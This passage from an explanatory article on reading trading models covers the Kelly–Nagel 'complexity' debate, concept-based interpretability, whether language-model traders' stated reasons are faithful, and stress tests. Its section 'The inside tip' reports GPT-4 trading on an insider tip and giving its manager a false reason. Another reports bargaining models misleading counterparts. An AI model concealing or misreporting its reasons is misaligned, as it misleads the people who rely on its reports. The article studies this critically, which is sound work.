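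Returns may also depend on many signals that are each too weak to pick out. Laguerre cites a result by Shen and Xiu that the lasso is unsuited to extracting such signals. Ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights but keeps every input, can beat a forecast of zero if the shrinkage is strong enough. If returns work this way, sparsity reduces accuracy even when the data are clean.

### The claim that complexity is a virtue

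Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) take the forecasters' reply furthest in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They claim to prove that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. In the slides *The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly advises analysts to use as many parameters as they can compute. Kelly also works for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods.

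Their model forecasts the monthly return on the US stock market from 1926 to 2020. It starts with 15 predictors, including dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and the previous month's market return. The program mixes these in random proportions and takes the sine or cosine of each mixture, which produces up to 12,000 features. A regression then gives each feature a weight, using only the latest 12 months of data, and the forecast sets the position in the market. Although the forecast is a linear formula in the features, nobody could interpret 12,000 weights on random mixtures.

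According to the textbooks, such a model should fail. When a regression has as many features as observations, usually only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and those weights can be huge. But with more features than observations, many sets fit exactly, and the method, known as ridgeless regression, uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Adding features can help by making a model's forecasts more cautious. Suppose the market returned 6 per cent in the only month on record. A model with one feature, equal to 1 that month, must give it a weight of 6. If there are two features, both equal to 1, the smallest weights that fit are 3 and 3. In a new month when the features are 1 and −1, the first model still forecasts 6 per cent, while the second forecasts zero.

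Kelly reports an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for the high-complexity model, most of it beyond what holding the market would explain, with a t-statistic of 2.9 for the excess. This is surprising because the model used only 12 months of data at a time, and dividend yields and interest rates change so slowly that a single year contains hardly any information about how the market responds to them.

### From 12,000 weights to 12

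Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, rewrote the forecast to find out where the performance came from. Let Z be a table with a row for each of the 12 months and a column for each feature, and let r be the list of the 12 returns that followed. The smallest weights that fit the data exactly are

b = Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹r

where the prime mark means swapping rows and columns. The forecast multiplies today's features, z, by these weights:

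forecast = z′b = [z′Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹] r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

The expression in square brackets is a list of 12 numbers, one for each past month, with r₁ as the latest return. The forecast is therefore a weighted sum of the last 12 market returns.

The weights w depend only on how similar the months are to one another. Multiplying two months' features together and adding up the products gives a similarity score. With thousands of random features of this kind, and after a rescaling that does not affect the weights, the score is almost exactly

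s = exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two months' 15 predictors. Identical months score 1 and very different months score close to 0.

Two past months are enough to show what follows. Let s₁ and s₂ be today's similarity to the latest and the earlier month, and let c be the similarity of those two months to each other. The formula in brackets then becomes

w₁ = (s₁ − c·s₂) / (1 − c²)

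w₂ = (s₂ − c·s₁) / (1 − c²)

The values of slow-moving predictors differ more between months that are further apart. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between consecutive months and 0.64 between months two apart. The latest return then gets a weight of 0.8 and the earlier one gets 0. If the predictors become twice as volatile, the squared distance d² quadruples, the similarities fall to 0.41 and 0.17, and the weights become 0.41 and 0.

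The published model also rescales each feature within the 12-month window. Nagel has no exact formula for this step, but he found that adding 0.69 times the average similarity to each of today's similarities approximates it well. The resulting weights on the latest return have a correlation of 0.99 with the published model's. With the same adjustment, the weights in the two-month example are 1.08 and 0.28 when the predictors are calm and 0.55 and 0.14 when they are volatile.

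Both sets of weights describe a momentum strategy. The model buys after rises, pays most attention to the latest month, and takes smaller positions when its predictors are volatile. Nagel wrote this pattern as a much simpler rule:

forecast = (0.05 / σ²) × (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + r₁₂) / 78

Here σ² is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the past year. If the market returned 1 per cent in each of the 12 months, the forecast is 1 per cent when σ² is 0.05 and 0.5 per cent when σ² is 0.1. A manager with this formula can predict the position closely and knows that a run of falls would reverse it.

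Attributions would probably not have led her there. SHAP would divide the forecast among the 15 predictors that each month's fitted model takes as inputs. Eleven of the 12 returns are not inputs, because they affect the forecast only through the fitted weights.

The weights w do not depend on the returns, but that alone does not prevent learning, since the same is true of ordinary regression. The difficulty is the short window. With decades of data, the months most like today would be scattered through history, and an average of the returns that followed them could be informative. But within a single year, the most similar month is nearly always the latest one.

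### Tests of the momentum account

Nagel compared the 12,000-feature model, the similarity formula and the simple rule on the same market data. The table gives yearly information ratios, which measure return per unit of risk after removing the part explained by market exposure. For the second row, he added an artificial series that made returns tend to reverse. For the third, he randomly flipped the signs of the predictors' monthly shocks, which destroys much of the predictors' information about returns but preserves their persistence and the changes in their volatility.

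| Data | 12,000 features | Similarity formula | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.255 | 0.306 | 0.388 |
| Returns with added reversals | −0.193 | −0.185 | −0.432 |
| Predictors with random signs | 0.228 | 0.278 | 0.388 |

The figure of 0.255 is slightly below the published 0.296 because Nagel left out a step that divides returns by their volatility, which can itself create a little predictability. When he added the simple rule's returns as a second benchmark beside the market, the complex model's unexplained return fell by about two-thirds, and its t-statistic dropped from 2.4 to 0.9. The remaining third is too small to distinguish from luck.

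The simple rule's higher ratio is good evidence that the extra parameters contributed little, but weak evidence that simple models forecast better, since Nagel designed the rule after examining the complex model's weights. The ratios also exclude trading costs. Scaled to a risk of 10 per cent a year beyond the market's, the simple rule earned an extra 3.9 per cent and the complex model 2.6. If each strategy traded four times the fund's value every year at a cost of 0.1 per cent, both would lose 0.4 points. The simple rule's costs would have to exceed the complex model's by more than 1.3 points to reverse the order, which seems unlikely for strategies with such similar positions.

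The test with random signs is the most persuasive of the three. The complex model lost only about a tenth of its information ratio when Nagel scrambled most of the information in its predictors. He acknowledges that some information may have survived in the predictors' volatility.

In the reversal test, the added series swings by about 10 per cent a month, roughly twice as much as the actual market, so no method could reliably detect a modest reversal pattern in 12 months of such data, and failing to profit would prove little. But the model kept betting on momentum and lost money, as Nagel's formula predicts. With a t-statistic of −1.8, the loss is not conclusive by itself.

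Malamud and colleagues noticed that their strategy reduced its exposure before recessions, and they took this as something the model had learned. Nagel attributes it to the predictors becoming more volatile at those times, which shrinks the weights. He also found that nearly all the gains from the three strategies came before the 1970s. An investor who knew she was buying market momentum could ask whether it still pays, but she might have no reason to expect the gains to stop if she believed the strategy relied on 12,000 useful features.

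### Kelly and Malamud's reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) answer that the recent challenges have little bearing on the theory or the empirical findings. They discuss how complex models learn from small samples and distinguish a model's nominal complexity (its number of parameters) from its effective complexity.

This distinction matters for another of Nagel's arguments. He calculated the best Sharpe ratio that such a regression could reach if returns depended on 12,000 unrelated predictors and the analyst observed them all. With 12 months of data, the ratio is 0.017 a year, and even without noise in returns it is only about 0.10, because 12 observations can reveal at most 12 directions in a space of 12,000. But the actual features all come from the same 15 predictors, so they are far from unrelated, and the model's effective complexity may be much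 lower. That would weaken Nagel's argument and make the parameter count a poor guide to what the model can learn.

Kelly and Malamud tested their explanation with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but had constant volatility. The strategy did poorly with these, which seems to show that the real predictors contain useful information. Nagel replies that constant volatility removes the volatility timing, so the strategy should also do poorly under his explanation. His own test with random signs keeps the changes in volatility, and the strategy's performance held up. His test therefore distinguishes the two explanations better.

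Kelly and Malamud have also replied to Buncic, who found that the advantage of complexity disappears when the analyst averages the forecasts from different random draws before measuring performance. They argue that averaging many simple models in effect creates a complex one. This is a fair point about Buncic's comparison, but it doesn't affect Nagel's, because the weights hardly vary between draws when there are 12,000 features.

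Buncic also objected that the original regression has no intercept, the constant term that most regressions include. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a separate set of slides in Korean, Kelly and Malamud defend the omission as a way to stop the model from learning the momentum effect. An intercept fitted to 12 months of returns is close to the average of those returns, which is a momentum signal. If Nagel is right, momentum entered the model anyway through the similarity weights.

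Elmore and Strauss (2025) reach a similar result with ridge regression. With a large penalty on the weights, forecasts from random features and a 12-month window were 97.5 per cent correlated with the average return over the past 12 months. They conclude that added complexity did not beat standard ridge regression or produce profitable strategies.

Nagel has the stronger argument about the 12-month market forecasts. His formula reproduces the model's weights, and his account explains why the strategy works better with 12 months of data than with longer windows. That result would be strange if the model were learning from its data, because more data should then improve its forecasts.

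The wider claim about complexity is still open, and Nagel accepts that complex models can beat simple ones that omit relevant predictors. The stronger evidence comes from models that compare many shares with one another. Didisheim, Ke and colleagues report in *Complexity in Factor Pricing Models* that models with more factors than observations beat simpler ones by a large margin. Nagel notes that in the same group's related work on US shares, Sharpe ratios were substantially higher with 360 months of data than with 12, which he takes as a sign that those models capture real patterns.

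Changing markets make complexity riskier. Laguerre derives a threshold, the signal-to-noise frontier, that determines whether a random-feature model does better or worse than a forecast of zero. The threshold rises if the relation between predictors and returns shifts after training. If the signal also weakens, the resulting distortion in the model's relative error grows with the number of features. Laguerre therefore sets a minimum penalty on the weights in advance, which makes a complex model safer to use but no easier to read. Portfolios built this way did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy.

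### Reading a language model's internal features

Researchers could identify momentum in the random-feature model because its forecast has a short formula. A language model that forecasts returns from news has no such formula, so researchers look inside it for features, meaning patterns in the numbers it computes between input and output. For example, a feature might be active whenever a story mentions a lawsuit.

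Madsen and colleagues explain why finding such a pattern does not show that the model uses it. A separate classifier may detect a concept in the model's internal numbers even though the model makes no use of it. A feature can also help to reconstruct those numbers without playing any part in the calculation. Testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention, in which researchers change only that feature and check whether the forecast moves by the predicted amount.

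Their own language model, Steerling-8B, makes the first part of this check straightforward. Just before the output, a layer splits the score for each possible next word into contributions from labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder. Suppose a similar model predicted whether a share would "rise" or "fall". Earnings growth adds 0.8 to the score for "rise" over "fall", a lawsuit subtracts 0.5 and the remainder adds 0.4. The total of 0.7 corresponds to a 67 per cent probability of "rise". Without the lawsuit, the total would be 1.2 and the probability 77 per cent. Because the layer only adds contributions together, removing the concept there is certain to produce this change. In an ordinary language model, the edit would pass through further layers that could amplify or cancel it.

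A concept's label can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. If the "lawsuit" concept also responds to bad news in general, a manager will wrongly expect it to have no effect when a company loses a customer. To test the label, she can delete the lawsuit from the story, run the model again and check whether the concept's contribution disappears and the probability rises to about 77 per cent. A different result could mean that the label is wrong, or that deleting the sentence also changed the other contributions.

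Madsen and colleagues report that building in the concepts slightly reduced performance, and that the reduction did not grow with model size. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developer's own results on general language tasks, and return forecasts depend on much weaker signals. The concept library has more than 33,000 entries, so a manager who reads only the ten largest contributions to a forecast could miss hundreds of small ones that together outweigh them.

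## The reasons that language-model traders give

Steerling-8B has a layer that adds up the contributions of labelled concepts, but most language models that trade do not. They give their reasons in ordinary sentences, usually a short paragraph with each order. It reads like an analyst's note, and a fund could send it to clients unedited. But the model generates it as output, just as it generates the trade.

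### From news to an order

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 language models manage simulated money at live prices for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. Each model ran one portfolio of 15 US stocks and cash, and another of contracts on Polymarket, where people bet on events such as a recession or a ceasefire.

Each day a program writes a long prompt for the model. For the share portfolio, the prompt contains the agent's past allocations and returns, up to ten days of prices, and headlines and summaries from the previous three days. It also lists aims, such as a good return for the risk taken. The model answers with a short text headed "reasoning" and a list of percentages that add up to 100. Ordinary code then works out the orders. If Apple makes up 8 per cent of the portfolio and the new target is 16, the code buys Apple shares.

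A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. In *LiveTradeBench* the agent writes its reasoning before the portfolio percentages, so the reasoning can influence the trade, which it could not do if it came afterwards. But the agent is told to give a "brief explanation about why this allocation improves return rate". That is an argument for the portfolio, and an agent can argue well for a portfolio without mentioning what led it to choose that portfolio.

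The reasons a model gives for a trade are likely to omit several influences on it. According to *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a small change in the wording of the prompt can switch an agent from buying to selling. Most of the models in *LiveTradeBench* also chose their words with some randomness, so part of a decision may be chance. A model that trades on historical data may remember what happened next, as Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their own tests in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*. It could buy Nvidia because it has read that the shares soared, but give demand for chips as its reason.

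Other software may also change the trade after the model has explained it. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes a design in which the reasoning step proposes actions, attaches a confidence score and checks them against limits, such as a maximum amount of borrowing. These limits may then determine the size of the order, as they did for the fund's $2 million purchase.

### Support, match and cause

Suppose an agent doubles its holding of Apple and writes that record iPhone sales make the company attractive. A manager can check whether sales were at a record (support) and whether the agent bought Apple, as its reasoning recommends (match). She can also ask whether the agent would have bought the shares without the sales news (cause), which is the only one of the three checks that tests faithfulness.

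The answers can differ. The sales figure may be correct and the purchase consistent with it, even though the agent would have bought anyway because the price had risen for five days. Or the agent may have misread the sales figure and bought because of the mistake. Its reason is then false but faithful, so the manager learns what went wrong.

The reasons that language-model traders give are often poorly supported. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found inconsistent data, misread financial figures and arithmetic mistakes in models' reasoning about shares. The models did many tasks well, but the errors recurred across models, prompts and test periods, and the reasoning could be plausible without being accurate.

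Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, gave agents two separate scores in tests that included financial advice. One measures how well the evidence the agent was allowed to use supports each stated reason, and the other records whether the agent chose the right option. Training improved small models by up to 49 percentage points on the first score and up to 29 on the second. The researchers call the first score "evidence faithfulness", which is confusing because the evidence can fully support a reason that had no effect on the choice. They also point out that this score checks each reason separately, so it doesn't measure whether the reasons together justify the decision.

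*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a model that favoured pairs of shares that move closely together but gave its reasons company by company. Suppose each of two shares has a weekly volatility of 4 per cent and the agent puts 20 per cent of the fund in each. If the shares move independently, the two holdings together move the fund's value by about 1.1 per cent a week. If their correlation is 0.9, the figure is about 1.6 per cent. The agent's explanation for each company could be accurate, but neither would mention this extra risk.

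Match is the easiest of the three to check, because it needs only the text and the order. In late August, the average cash holding of the agents in *LiveTradeBench* fell from 17 to 7.5 per cent, and GPT-4.1 wrote that it was raising its exposure to technology shares after strong earnings. Yu and colleagues point out that the reasoning fits the fall in cash, which is to be expected, since the prompt asked for an argument in favour of the new portfolio. Match can still fail. In one set-up that Huang, Alrassan and colleagues tested, with a Claude model and a GPT model in different roles, the reasoning was coherent in 10 of 17 runs but the allocation did not follow from it.

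### Do the agents respond to the market?

Yu and colleagues tested whether their agents were guessing by replaying each portfolio late. With a delay of two days, Wednesday's return comes from the portfolio the agent chose on Monday. If its choices had nothing to do with current conditions, a delay should make no systematic difference. They computed

Δₖ = CRₖ − CR₀

where CRₖ is the cumulative return with a delay of k days and CR₀ the return without one. A negative Δ means that the delay did harm.

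On Polymarket, returns fell by about 2 per cent as the delay grew. For shares, a two-day delay raised returns by a negligible 0.03 per cent, and longer delays lowered them. The researchers conclude that the agents do not act randomly.

The result for shares is weaker than it looks, because the delayed portfolios may have been measured over fewer days. The printed formula multiplies the daily returns from day k to day T − k − 1, where k is the delay and T is the number of days in the test. With 50 days and a delay of 16, it covers only 18 days, compared with all 50 when there is no delay. The agents gained 3.6 per cent on average in the share market. If the software follows the formula, an agent that earned this average at a constant daily rate would seem to lose about 2.3 percentage points from a delay that had no effect. On Polymarket the average agent lost 22 per cent, so a shorter period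 should have made the delayed portfolios look better. They did worse, which makes the Polymarket result more convincing.

Even a clear result would concern only the timing of trades, not the reasons for them. A program that buys whatever rose yesterday responds to the current market, so a delay would change its returns. If a language model attached a paragraph about company news to each trade, the program would still pass the test, even though the news played no part in its decisions.

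### Counting reasons

To find out how the agents decide, Yu and colleagues gave each day's reasoning to a second language model, which marked whether the text referred to news, past prices or the agent's current holdings. News came up most often, followed by prices and then holdings. Texts about Polymarket referred more to news, while those about shares referred more to price trends. Many mentioned several sources. The paper concludes that the agents rely on all of these, but the researchers counted only mentions, which may not reflect what influenced the decisions.

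Two agents could write the same paragraph every morning, citing the headlines, while one follows the headlines and the other buys whenever the price rose the day before. Good headlines usually accompany rising prices, so the two agents would place the same orders on most days, and the second model would give them identical scores. Their orders would differ when the headlines are good but the price has fallen, and an experimenter could create such a case by editing the prompt. If she replaces the good headlines with neutral ones and the order stays the same, the headlines did not determine the order, however often the agent cites them.

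The low count for holdings is a good reason for doubt. An example prompt in the paper lists one agent's allocations on 10 and 23 October. Apple's weight doubled from 8 to 16 per cent, but none of the other 15 weights changed by more than 3 percentage points. The agent may have started from its old portfolio and adjusted it slightly, in which case its holdings determined most of the new allocation. One example can't show whether it did, and stable news would also produce stable weights. Still, an agent asked why an allocation improves returns is unlikely to answer that it kept what it had.

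*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) uses a second model to check traders' written plans for 20 kinds of behaviour, such as buying in the hope of reselling at a higher price. The second model has to quote the exact passage that supports each label. Readers can use these quotes to check the labels, but even an accurate label doesn't show that the plan reflects how the trader made its decision.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) draws more cautious conclusions from such texts. It compares a Gemini model's reasoning when it improves its price offer by a small step with its reasoning when it accepts the other side's price. The model wrote more about protecting its margin in the first case and more about urgency in the second. The paper treats this as only suggestive, because the reasoning need not reflect the computation behind the decision. The researchers could see only Gemini's reasoning,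 so they make no claim about the other models in the study.

### Same market, different trades

*TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language-model traders with 19 students and faculty members at Harvard. All traded Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in a simulation of the first quarter of 2024. Agents often made different decisions under identical market conditions. When they had to commit all their money, GPT-5 and three other large models returned about 30 per cent on average, with a maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) of about 12 per cent. Two smaller models, Gemini-2.5-lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, returned less than 4 per cent, with drawdowns below 2.5 per cent.

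The returns cover only three shares in a single quarter, so they are weak evidence of which model trades best. The spread does show that a typical reason is incomplete. If one agent buys heavily "because earnings are strong" and another sees the same earnings and hardly trades, earnings can't be the whole explanation. Something about the model or its instructions also matters, perhaps a tendency to take large positions. The agents also gathered part of their information themselves, so some of the spread may come from reading different reports about the same market.

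The researchers also recorded a decision after each type of information, such as company fundamentals, market indicators and news. People's early decisions usually agreed with their final ones. The language models' intermediate decisions often differed sharply from the final action and matched it only at the last stage. If an agent recommends selling after reading the fundamentals but ends up buying, a report that quotes its view of the fundamentals will mislead the client. But agreement between stages, like a good stability score, does not show that the reasons are faithful.

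Li and colleagues checked the human traders' stated reasons by logging how long each person spent on each source and comparing this with the sources the person later called influential. The rankings largely agreed, with fundamentals and market data ahead of news and sentiment. There is no comparable measure for the language models, but the researchers could withhold sources from them. An agent that saw only market data earned 33.1 per cent at the first stage of the pipeline, and adding fundamentals, news and sentiment lowered its return and increased its drawdown. The added sources therefore changed the trades, probably for the worse. Testing whether the agent's stated reasons were faithful would also require comparing them with these changes, order by order.

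TrustTrade, the system that Li and colleagues propose, mainly improves support. Several models report on the same share, and software splits the reports into single claims and groups the ones that resemble each other. A group's score is

S = α × (share of reports containing the claim) + (1 − α) × (average similarity within the group)

where α sets the balance between the two. If three of four reports contain a claim, their wording gives a similarity of 0.9 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.825. The trader mostly uses claims with high scores. In the 2024 test, the filter raised average returns from about 10 to 26 per cent, and the maximum drawdown also rose, from about 3 to 8.

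Comparing models' answers helps catch a mistake that only one of them makes. It helps less when they all rely on the same inaccurate article, so trading agents' responses to false news need to be tested separately. Li and colleagues also warn that filtering claims by agreement may discard a correct one that only one model has found.

### Well-argued debates

Huang, Alrassan and colleagues tested whether better reasoning leads to better trades. They had language models debate in different roles, such as economist, price-pattern specialist and risk manager. Each agent proposes a portfolio for the next quarter, criticises the others' proposals and revises its own. Another model then combines the revised portfolios, or the program averages them. In the most structured version, the agents cite numbered evidence for every claim and supporting claims for every position, so a reader can trace a holding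 back to the data. However, the agents write these links themselves, so the links do not prove that the cited evidence led to the holding.

GPT-5 scored each argument from 0 to 1 for logical validity, support from evidence, attention to alternatives and "causal alignment", and the researchers averaged the four scores. An agent loses marks for causal alignment if, for example, it claims that higher interest rates will make shares fall but offers only a correlation as evidence. The score does not measure faithfulness, which is whether the argument caused the agent's own trade.

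More structured prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84, but across 210 runs the score had a correlation of only 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio and 0.03 with total return. The researchers explain that the score measures how coherent an argument is, not whether its conclusion is true.

The 210 runs used only 35 market scenarios, six times each. About two-thirds of the scores lay between 0.81 and 0.86, so the runs contain very few examples of bad reasoning. Comparing paired runs in the same scenario removes the effect of the market and gives correlations of −0.02 and 0.01. This is fair evidence that improving arguments that are already good does not raise returns, but it doesn't show that bad arguments are harmless. *LiveTradeBench* reports that models trained to reason at length traded no better than others, but this is also inconclusive, because one of them, o3, had the second-highest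 return on shares.

The debates also show how an order can depend on something other than its stated reasons. In one set-up, four agents debated for five rounds. They first proposed holding between 10 and 50 per cent in cash, but by the last round all four proposed between 55 and 61 per cent. Their reasoning scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues attribute the change to agents giving way to one another, which an agent is unlikely to give as a reason for holding cash. But the critiques may have persuaded some of the agents, and the researchers ran this set-up only twice.

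In a larger experiment with two agents, the researchers stopped each agent from changing its portfolio by more than 10 per cent in a revision. The Sharpe ratio rose by 0.14, a difference that chance would produce about 3 per cent of the time. With a third agent, the gain shrank to 0.04 and could easily be due to chance. Another intervention, which made agents repair weak causal arguments, raised their reasoning scores but, if anything, lowered the Sharpe ratio.

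### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ask in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. This criterion is close to the earlier definition of understanding, and applying it does not require knowing the model's true reasons.

They gave 18 language models short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. One task was to judge whether an employee would soon leave the company. They then took a second case from the same data that differed in at most two respects, such as salary and overtime. Five other language models predicted the first model's answer to the second case, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is

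gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the predictors correct 10 of their 30 mistakes and the gain is 33 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent, depending on the model.

An explanation might help simply because it is sensible, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer.

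| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was more useful than an outside model's in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But an outside model given only the question and the answer supplied between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so another capable model could have guessed most of what the predictors learned.

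Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 12.9 per cent for a small Gemma model. For the other eight models in their table, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the rate ranged from 5.8 to 8.8 per cent and averaged about 7. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

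None of the tasks involved trading. They covered health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas, and the gain ranged from 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes, so it would be unsafe to assume a figure for markets. A trading agent also chooses many percentages at once rather than a single yes or no. If the 7 per cent rate applied, an agent that places 20 orders a day would give one or two highly misleading explanations a day on average. The second case was always close to the first, so even a high gain would be weak evidence that an explanation from a calm day helps predict what the agent does in a crash.

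Randomness also limits how well any explanation can help predict a model's answers. When the researchers repeatedly asked two of the models the same questions, the answers sometimes changed. For Qwen3-32B, one of the two, even a predictor that always picked the model's most common answer to each question would have reached a gain of only 78 per cent.

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Mayne and colleagues, including a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2026 that developers still had few tools for testing this. They added that their own score may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case, because it is an average.

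### The inside tip

The models in these prediction tasks had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results hold when a model has one. Scheurer and co-authors created such an incentive in a 2023 simulation in which GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform. GPT-4 received an inside tip about a share and traded on it. Although the prompt did not tell it to lie, it then gave its own manager another reason for the trade and did not mention the tip.

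*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the experimenters supplied the role, the goal and the pressure, so the model may only have continued a story about a dishonest trader. The simulation therefore does not establish that GPT-4 intended to deceive. This is a reasonable point about intentions, but it matters less to a manager who relies on the report, because the report left out the tip and would have misled her either way.

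The objection does affect how to read the rates. Instructions that discouraged or tolerated such behaviour substantially changed how often the model traded on the tip, and the experimenters looked for deception only in runs where it did. If 50 of 100 simulated managers trade on a tip and 40 of those hide it, the concealment rate is 80 per cent among those who traded and 40 per cent overall. Different instructions would change both figures.

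GPT-4 is also several generations old. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception with more than 1,500 cases, criticises earlier work, including this simulation, for examining particular pressures within a single task. *DecepEval* compares matched cases with and without a given condition, such as an incentive or opportunity to deceive. This is a better way to find out what makes deception more likely.

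Newer models mislead the other side when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, haggle over goods such as rice and soap. In some trials only one side knew both parties' price limits. GPT-5.2, itself one of the five, rated the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". Hiding one's lowest price from a buyer is ordinary bargaining, unlike hiding the reason for a trade from one's own manager, as happened in the insider-trading simulation. Training the agents to earn more from their deals also made them less honest, which is more relevant to a fund because it would have the same motive to train its trading agent for profit.

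### Letting the model write the rule

A fund can also use a language model without relying on the reasons it gives for each day's trades. *AlphaForgeBench* recommends testing models on whether they can design a trading strategy instead of whether they can choose each order. The model writes a formula or a short program once, and ordinary code then uses it to trade every day. The same inputs always give the same order, and rewording a headline has no effect unless the formula or program uses the headline's wording.

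The model's explanation of why it chose the formula may still be poor or invented, but the manager does not need it to predict the next trade. She can read the formula if it is short, or run it on any market conditions, real or hypothetical, if it is long. As with any readable rule, she loses this advantage if one of the inputs comes from a language model.

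## Stress tests and scenario analysis of trading behaviour

Scenario analysis and stress tests show what a trading model does under particular conditions. A manager runs the model under those conditions and records the positions it takes, without having to read its rule. (In the rules that govern trading, "stress test" can also mean a check on a system's capacity.) Both methods work on any trading model, including a neural network or a language-model agent, because they use only its inputs and outputs. The results depend heavily on how the tester chooses the conditions.

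### Replaying history

The simplest test is to feed the model recorded data, day by day, as if it were trading at the time. Suppose a tester replays 20 days through the calm/turbulent model and can see the market and the model's positions, but not its rule. If each day has an independent one-in-ten chance of being turbulent, the probability of no turbulent days is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. In that case, she would record only positions of 100 and −100 and conclude that the model always follows the trend.

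Turbulent days usually come in clusters, which makes this mistake more likely. Suppose turbulent spells last ten days on average and calm ones 90, so that one day in ten is still turbulent. The replay starts in a calm spell with probability 0.9, and each calm day has a 1 in 90 chance of being the last of its spell, so the probability of 20 calm days in a row is 0.9 × (89/90)¹⁹, or about 73 per cent.

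A replay that includes turbulence can mislead too, because several things change at once in real markets. Suppose a model follows the trend in calm markets and trades against it in turbulent ones. When a calm, rising market becomes a turbulent, falling one, the model cuts its long position from 100 units to 50. The tester may conclude that it halves its position to limit risk, but it would have gone short if prices had kept rising during the turbulence.

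A manager learns more from replaying several different market regimes. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had language-model agents trade 56 large US shares through the rising market of 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The agents made decisions about once a week and could hold cash but not go short. In runs that hid names and dates, they had on average 69 per cent of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February 2020, 14 per cent at its low on 23 March, and 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the rebound. The replay shows an investor that the agents would have sold during this crash and bought back late.

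Individual runs varied widely around the averages, however. The proportion held in shares over a whole period ranged from 2 to 98 per cent across runs. When two runs of the same model in the same period differed only in the random seed, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. A manager therefore needs repeated runs of the particular agent she uses.

A replay also assumes that the model receives only information that existed at the time. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32 per cent per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, but it lost 0.07 per cent when the test used the time of publication. Many of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so the first version traded at prices set before the news existed. A replay also assumes that the model's own orders would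 not have changed what happened next. Wang's test charges agents extra for large orders, but it still uses historical prices afterwards.

### Hypothetical shocks

The next crash may not resemble any past one, so testers also use invented scenarios. Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, give a 3-point rise in interest rates and a 30 per cent fall in shares as standard examples. They point out that a shock to one market alone is unrealistic, because a 30 per cent fall in US shares would also move bond yields, exchange rates and volatility.

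Their method works out what the other markets would most probably do. The simplest version assumes that returns follow a normal distribution. If average returns are close to zero, the most likely move in asset B after a shock to asset A is

move in B = ρ × (σ_B / σ_A) × (move in A)

where ρ is the correlation between them and σ_A and σ_B are their volatilities. If B is twice as volatile as A and the correlation is 0.6, a 5 per cent fall in A comes with a 6 per cent fall in B. If the correlation rises to 0.9 in a crisis, the figure is 9 per cent. The tester has to decide whether to estimate these numbers from the whole record or only from periods of distress, when there are fewer data.

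For a fixed portfolio, the tester can then multiply each holding by its shock. A trading model changes its holdings while the shock unfolds, so its profit or loss depends on the path of the shock as well as its size. Suppose the calm/turbulent model holds 100 shares at $100 each and the price falls to $90. If this happens overnight, the model loses $1,000. If the price instead falls by $1 a day for ten days and the market still counts as calm, the model loses $100 on the first day, goes short by 100 shares and gains $900 over the next nine days, for a net profit of $800.

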